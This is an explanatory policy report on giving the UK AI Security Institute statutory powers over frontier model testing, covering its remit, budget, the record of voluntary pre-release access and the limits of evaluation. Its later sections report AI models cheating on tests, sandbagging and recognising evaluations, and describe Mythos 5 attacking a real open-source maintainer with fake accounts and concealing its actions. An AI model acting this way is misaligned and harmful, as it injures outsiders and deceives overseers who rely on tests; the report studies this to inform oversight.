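# Whether to give the UK AI Security Institute statutory powers over frontier model testing

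## What is the AI Security Institute and what can it do without legal powers?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them, and tell ministers and the models' developers what they find. No Act of Parliament establishes AISI or gives it powers, so developers can refuse to give it access to unreleased models. On 18 November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for legislation to change this, but on 6 December the Business Secretary rejected mandatory pre-release testing.

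A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. The model gains these abilities during training, a long computation in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The developer does not build them in one by one, so it has to find out afterwards what the model can do.

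Testers find out by running evaluations, which *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties". The paper came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent until the summer of 2026. In one kind of evaluation, a model tries to break into a sealed-off computer network and testers record how far it gets. In another, specialists try to get the model past the safeguards that should stop it from helping a criminal. Pre-release testing is evaluation by someone outside the developer before the public can use the model. Developers also run their own tests, but DSIT pointed out in 2023 that governments and other outsiders had no way to verify the results.

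### Origin and remit

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small government team that started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

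DSIT gave the new institute three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers "on a voluntary basis". It also specified that the institute would not be a regulator. The institute would not declare any system safe, because evaluations may miss abilities or overrate safeguards. Companies would still decide whether to release their models, and the institute would bear no responsibility for those decisions.

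Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). Ten days later he told Parliament that its staff would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He presented this as what they had always done, which is not quite right, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to evaluate. The change narrowed the remit in that respect and added a team on criminal misuse, but it did not alter the method. Kyle promised tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and in the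 same statement relied on partnerships with the companies to do the work.

### Staff and money

DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report and accounts that by the end of March 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The staff figure leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams, which AISI lists separately on its website.

In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to maintain current operations. With a flat budget and rising prices, AISI would slowly shrink in real terms while the number and ability of the models grew. The department warned that it might move money between programmes and that the figures were a guide.

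Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026 that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (AiSeek, 2026) gives the underlying sums as £80 million a year for AISI and more than £2 trillion worldwide. The percentage matches these sums, but £80 million is a third more than the £60 million in the published plan for 2026/27.

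New money probably accounts for the difference. On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the sum without tying it to particular years. Spread over six years, it would raise the annual budget to exactly £80 million; spread over the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise it to £100 million. Until the government publishes a revised yearly plan, £60 million is the documented figure and £80 million is the MI6 chief's. Either way, the percentage compares the cost of one research body with everything the world spends on AI, so it is little help in judging how much good testing costs.

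Besides its funding, the AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which matters because running a large model through thousands of trials takes a lot of computing power.

### Where AISI sits in government

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of 22 July moved responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the rest of government. It also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, gave online safety and telecoms to the culture department, and renamed the business department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

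ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* described DSIT's responsibilities as merging into the business department, which is fair for much of the science budget but wrong for AISI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, according to a letter of 7 September from the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The Business Secretary spoke about testing frontier models in December but heads a different department from the one that houses AISI.

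Because of AISI's legal status, the prime minister did not need a new law to move it, and would not need one to merge it with another body or close it.

An Act is a law that Parliament has passed and the monarch has approved. It can create a public body, give that body powers and put obligations on private companies. Secondary legislation is a set of detailed rules that ministers can make only under powers given by an Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject these rules but not rewrite them. Ministers can also direct civil servants through an announcement, but they cannot use one to oblige a company to hand over a model.

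A regulator is a body with legal powers to enforce rules. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. An arm's-length body is a public organisation that ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day. A body can be one without the other, because the first term refers to its powers and the second to its distance from ministers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is both. The Met Office, which forecasts the weather, is an arm's-length body but not a regulator.

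AISI is part of a government department, not a separate public body. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as "a DSIT directorate", meaning a division of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a briefing that month, *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke expected AISI to separate from government and become an arm's-length body. It had not done so by 14 July 2026, when DSIT's official map of its agencies and public bodies listed the Met Office, the Information Commissioner and a dozen or so others, but not AISI (DSIT, 2026). Eight days later, AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which is also a government department.

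Distance from ministers would not by itself have given AISI any power over developers. DSIT explained that some arm's-length bodies are created by Acts that set out their independence, while others are only administrative arrangements made for focus or efficiency. AISI has no Act behind it, so it cannot require a developer to provide a model or share internal test results, and it cannot delay a release. A company that refuses to cooperate breaks no law.

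An Act that sets up a public body commonly requires it to report to Parliament on its work. AISI has no such Act and answers to Parliament through its minister. Byrne wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, because the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, heard nothing definite until September, and was then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences.

### One model, from training to release

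Suppose a developer in California finishes training a frontier model in early March and hopes to release it in mid-April.

The developer first chooses whether to tell AISI about a new model. British law does not require a company to announce that it has trained a frontier model, so if the developer says nothing, AISI may learn of the model only from the launch publicity.

Even if a developer contacts AISI, or AISI hears of a model and asks to see it, the developer can refuse. DSIT reported in 2026 that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". Those companies are therefore more likely to agree, but they signed voluntarily, and a new developer without an agreement has no obligation to give AISI access. Developers do have decent reasons to agree. Testing for weapons risks takes secret knowledge that only governments hold, and a developer can benefit from it without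 hiring weapons scientists. It may also prefer to hear about a dangerous flaw from AISI than to read about it later in a newspaper. The next section examines the record of voluntary access to see how often such reasons have been enough.

AISI and our developer then have to agree on terms for the testing. AISI would like one version of the model with its safeguards in place, to see whether its testers can get round them, and one without, to see what the model could do for someone who had. It would also like the results of the developer's own tests. The developer offers only the protected version, through the same kind of connection that paying customers will use, and no documents. AISI can accept or decline the offer. If it accepts, the model's refusals may hide abilities that the testers never get to measure.

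The developer also controls the schedule. If it promises three weeks of testing but brings its launch forward in the second week because a rival has announced one, the testers might have only nine days in all. That is enough for quick automated tests, but it may not be enough for a specialist to probe the model, study the answers and try again. Having less time also makes evaluators more likely to underestimate a system, which can happen even when they are not rushed. DSIT called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and put it on the institute's research list at the start.

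On the ninth day, AISI reports that its testers have found a way to make the model help with a cyber attack, and it recommends a fix. Ministers praise this part of the process most. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in March that AISI measures what models can do and recommends ways to reduce the risk, and that its tests have uncovered a large number of vulnerabilities. A developer that cares about its product will often want to fix them. But it may fix a vulnerability only partly, or decide that the attack is too far-fetched to fix, and it does not have to let AISI check the result. It can also keep training the model after the tests end and release a version that AISI never tested.

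The developer alone decides whether to release a model. AISI can warn the Cabinet Office, and a minister can call the company's chief executive, which may well work if the company values its standing in London. If the call fails, neither the minister nor AISI has a testing law to invoke. AISI does not certify models, so a release after testing carries no official approval, though someone skimming the launch announcement could easily think it does.

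Once a model is public, AISI can do some of its work without an invitation from the developer. Its staff can use the model as any customer can, and they do test models after launch as well as before. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, they can examine it on their own machines for as long as they like. But by then everyone else has the same access. A developer can still repair or switch off a closed model, but it cannot do this to copies of an open-weight model that other people have already made.

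## How reliable has voluntary access to unreleased models been?

Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have let AISI test several of their most important models before release. They were slow to start, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them to hold new models back until American agencies had tested them first. Other large developers have no public record of taking part. The public record is also incomplete because ministers refuse to list the models AISI receives.

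### Promises and first results, 2023 to 2024

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting where Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Most of the publicly documented early access has come from the same three companies.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and a few other companies in a statement with a group of governments. No Chinese company was a party to it. The statement recognised that both governments and companies should help test the next generation of models, before and after release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the agreement a landmark, but it was not legally binding and did not specify which models a company would hand over, how early, or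 in what form.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not acted on this promise, though it was loose enough to be hard to break outright. Only Google DeepMind had offered anything close to early access; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

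In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises on risk assessment and safety. They agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, and the text listed a developer's home government as one possible evaluator. For an American company, that is the US government, so it could keep its commitments without ever giving the UK AI Security Institute a model to test.

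Voluntary access improved during 2024. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, it announced that the UK institute had tested the model before release and shared the results with its US counterpart. The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year. The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. Neither government had to wait for the other to test these models, and the institutes published joint reports on both.

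### A record with gaps

AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. DSIT gave a total of more than 30 for March 2026, but Narayan had already given Parliament that figure in October 2025, and he repeated it in April 2026, so either the pace had dropped or nobody had updated the figure.

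These totals are a poor guide to early access because they combine unreleased models with ones already public. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models or access, for commercial and security reasons, and that AISI publishes results where it can.

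The policy may well help AISI keep its partners' trust. But Parliament cannot check whether the voluntary system works, and a developer can decline access without anyone outside government noticing. The public learns of a test only when the developer or AISI chooses to mention it, so the published record probably makes access look more reliable than it is.

Meta and xAI are the most conspicuous absences. Both joined the Bletchley statement, but neither they nor AISI appear to have named any Meta or xAI model that the institute tested before release. Given the minister's silence, this does not prove they refused. xAI at least accepts government testing in principle. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the company had joined Google and Microsoft in an agreement with the American government.

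No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given AISI an unreleased model either. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but those did not promise AISI access. For China's many open-weight models, AISI can still keep Kyle's promise to test models from any country, but only after their release.

### September and October 2026

The US government began controlling who could use American models some months before it took an interest in British testing. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a directive from the US Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI then planned a limited release of its next model at the administration's request, and Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) described a shift of power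 from the companies to the government in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

AISI still had deep access that summer. It tested seven models, including Mythos 5, between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI's version of Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. During the tests, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

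On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners only, without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time that Anthropic had bypassed the institute. If Politico's 2024 reporting was right, that can only mean the first time since the two began working together. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that British officials feared American developers were turning protectionist. The government nevertheless avoided criticising Anthropic. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to keep people safer.

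A better example for the government is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested "only last week" before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Taken literally, the quote would mean that AISI tested Astra in the few days before its launch, though the spokesperson may only have been dating the release loosely.

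On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

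Astra does not quite disprove that, because American testers could have finished with it before AISI began, and the policy as described concerns who goes first. But if little time remains before launch, going second can shut AISI out as effectively as a ban. For example, AISI would have one day to test a model if American testers finished the day before launch.

The report appeared two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models and counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. This goes further than the evidence, because neither company had answered Kelly's questions and it is unknown whether AISI had seen the models before their release.

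British ministers meanwhile lobbied the companies and the US government. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarised the report as restoring access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes work by Narayan. The next day the minister told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government had worked with the laboratories and Washington "to retain access". The talks had run from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

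### How much of this is on the record?

Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to "a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government on wider access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model, as Stan noted.

Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed sources. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, attributed Politico's account to a person familiar with the matter and the senior American official. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to reporters, and the companies either declined to comment or did not respond. The request almost certainly happened, given the sources in both governments and a minister's statement to Parliament about talks with Washington to keep access. Its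 date, exact wording and legal force remain unknown. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop, but Politico's sources described a request, and nobody has produced an order.

It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1. Butcher wrote that it did, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. But the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and Anthropic has not publicly given a reason. The July incident may also explain it, alone or together with the request, because Anthropic had just paused some outside testing of the kind AISI would have wanted to do.

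*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a Reuters story that relied on the Telegraph and included no response from Trump's representatives or the two companies. Narayan's statement only partly supports the reported reversal. He never mentioned a block, and he spoke of retaining access, while the newspapers wrote of restoring it. The one model he named came from Google, which Politico had not listed among the companies that received the request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) interprets his statement as covering those two companies' models. That is a natural reading, but the evidence would be stronger if he had named one of their models.

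*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But the gap for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted 40 days when the Telegraph's story appeared, and Narayan did not tell Parliament whether AISI had received the model since.

The table lists the main models for which there is public evidence of whether AISI had access before release. It includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and AISI assessed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

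| Release or test | Model and developer | Did AISI have it before release? | For how long? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | Yes | Not known | Anthropic's launch announcement |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | Yes, with the US institute | Not known | Joint report by the two institutes |
| December 2024 | o1, OpenAI | Yes, with the US institute | Not known | Joint report by the two institutes |
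| November 2025 | Gemini 3, Google DeepMind | Yes, according to a parliamentary question | Not known | Narayan's answer, which did not dispute it |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Tested around the time of its announcement; order unclear | Not known | AISI |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5, Anthropic | Tested after launch; earlier access unclear | Four-day exercise | iTnews |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | No | None | Jones; Stan |
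| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Yes | Not known; perhaps days | Cabinet Office, in AJ Bell |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic; GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI | Not known | Not known | Kelly |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, Google | Yes, by implication | Testing under way on 12 October | Narayan |

The column on length of access is nearly empty, which makes the system hard to judge. A "yes" could mean two months with a model without safeguards or two days with the version customers get.

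### Was goodwill the weak point?

Anthropic had cooperated with AISI for two years, but it launched Mythos 5.1, a model in two of the fields that matter most to the institute, without showing it to British testers. Ministers then had to ask for access back. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. His post is quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

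One missed model in two years is still a decent record for an arrangement with no legal force. OpenAI let AISI test Astra in the same week. Only weeks before, Anthropic had let the institute work with Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, which a company that wanted to stop British testing is unlikely to do. If the White House request does explain the omission, Anthropic may have been willing to cooperate throughout.

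The events of 2024 are therefore better evidence against relying on goodwill. Five months after the companies made a public promise at a summit, most still had not given AISI early access, and nobody reported that the US government was preventing them. Meta and xAI may still not have done so.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". He argued that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that it was not serious for Britain to base its strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. On this view, a British testing law would have changed nothing in September, because the obstacle was a foreign government.

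If the Commerce Department had banned the export of Mythos 5.1, as it did with Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed a British testing duty without breaking American law, and an American company in that position would obey Washington. The European Union already has a binding AI law, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months to test Mythos 5 and did not have Mythos 5.1 in September either. ENISA does not enforce that law, so its experience is better evidence of how tightly access is restricted than of what a legal duty can achieve.

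As far as anyone has reported, no American law stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from sharing models with AISI in September; the White House had only asked them not to. A company that has only goodwill to weigh against such a request will usually comply. If the companies had been legally required to share their models, they could at least have replied that they had no choice, and British ministers would have had more to argue from than friendship. The administration might then have ordered the companies not to share. It gave way within weeks when Britain lobbied, which suggests that it did not care enough to do so, but nobody has reported what Britain offered in return, if anything.

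Even then, much would have depended on the wording of the law. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty that applied when a developer released a model in Britain would not have covered it. Such a duty would have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which went on general release three weeks later. To cover Mythos 5.1, Parliament would have had to require testing of a model that nobody in Britain could yet use.

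## What can a government learn from testing a model before release?

A law that requires developers to submit to tests is only as useful as the tests. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it can do at least that much. If it fails, they know much less, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a demonstrated ability a lower bound on what a system can do. Testing is therefore more useful to a government as early warning of danger than as reassurance that a model is safe.

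### Cyber attack

AISI starts with short, self-contained problems. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. It works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and use tools. AISI repeats most tasks ten times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Where the developer allows it, AISI also switches off the filters that block cyber attacks.

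The harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and the testers record how many the model completes with a given amount of computing power.

AISI used the short problems to measure a trend, which it published in May 2026 as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It defined each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates to calculate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. This length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

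AISI then fitted an exponential curve through the best models at each date. By February 2026, the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's estimate of 8 months the previous November. At the slower rate, the length grows almost threefold in a year, and at the faster rate, almost sixfold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend.

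The direction of the trend is well supported. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply 4.2 months for software tasks. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

The level of ability is much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks last eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of such a model's ability. The ranges also have no defenders, so a minister cannot infer from a completed range whether the model could get into a well-protected hospital network. In September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported the finding to Parliament, rounded to five months.

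### Biological misuse and safeguards

AISI first tests what models know about biology and chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook them in biology at the start of 2024.

Laboratory work takes more than answering questions, so AISI next asks the model for a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. To check the grades, AISI had a selection of the protocols tried in a laboratory.

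Some tests examine how people perform with a model's help. In one study, volunteers without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is probably the most useful kind of result for a government, because it measures how much a model helps someone who lacks the skill. However, the volunteers only wrote plans and did not have to make the experiment work. The odds ratio also does not mean that volunteers with a model were 4.7 times as likely to write a feasible protocol.

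AISI's specialists test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or structuring requests that get past a model's refusals and filters, and recording how much effort this takes. For certain kinds of malicious request, breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months earlier. AISI still found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested. *Updates on AISI's work* reports an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) against the best-defended systems.

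A safeguard finding is useful only if somebody acts on it. In one documented case, a test result led OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the stronger protections as stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of sessions in which it uses tools. OpenAI made this assessment under its own rules, so the case is good evidence that a capability result can lead a developer to act, but weaker evidence that a finding from AISI would.

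### Loss of control

AISI has to ask whether a model could escape human control and whether it would try. It tests the ability with simplified tasks such as self-replication, where the model must copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but in 2025 AISI had no evidence of any model doing it unprompted.

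To find out what a model would do, testers build a scenario that gives it an opportunity to misbehave, then read its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring ability. A government still has to test how a new model behaves even if it knows how able the model is, because behaviour does not simply follow from ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model in one analysis tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

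### The July 2026 test

The July 2026 test that affected real people was a cyber range challenge in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Across 122 runs, the models took 19 actions outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Such behaviour had been going on for about three days when AISI's security team noticed odd outgoing traffic and stopped every run within an hour.

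Some of the causes were ordinary. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. But Mythos 5 also went outside the exercise in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

AISI then replayed the episode without an internet connection, using a simulator to generate replies to the model's commands (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling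 it not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

The researchers also questioned the model separately. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking when it returned to the task, so a tester who had only questioned it would have been falsely reassured.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers catalogued supported carrying on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

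AISI has accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", though he had a reservation about the monitoring. Narayan, who is responsible for AISI, told Parliament that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and other incidents over the summer.

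Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

A tester that asks for the most dangerous version of a model takes on a duty to contain it, monitor it while it runs and tell anyone it affects. AISI now requires a reason each time it gives a model internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Restricting internet access may make a model look weaker than it is, since a human attacker would have the internet, but the changes are still worth making. If Parliament obliges companies to hand over models with their safeguards off, it should place matching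 obligations on whoever receives them.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the July behaviour was a one-off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which it stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated.

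| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

AISI ran all eight models with their cyber filters off and their full reasoning visible, so it had evidently obtained Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched in September without AISI's involvement.

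Astra's 32% may be higher than its rate on a real network would be, because it nearly always recognised that the replies were fabricated and might be more careful with real ones. The rates for Anthropic's later models may instead be too low. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that someone might be testing its conduct, while the later models suspected this much more often. The fall from 60% to almost nothing may therefore reflect better training or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's data cannot settle the question.

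OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the company's safety tests of the model, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It tells readers to weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Campus Technology reported that Astra has also become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. This weakens the main method of detecting evaluation awareness, which is to read the chain of thought.

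More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with countermeasures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count a model's bad behaviour as evidence even when the model states that nothing is real, because it can be wrong. Mythos 5, for example, described a real maintainer as simulated while attacking that person. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

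### Time, effort and later versions

A short test can miss behaviour that appears only in long use. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's conduct for 24 hours before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An outside body with a week or two is likely to miss more than Anthropic, which had its own model and staff on hand.

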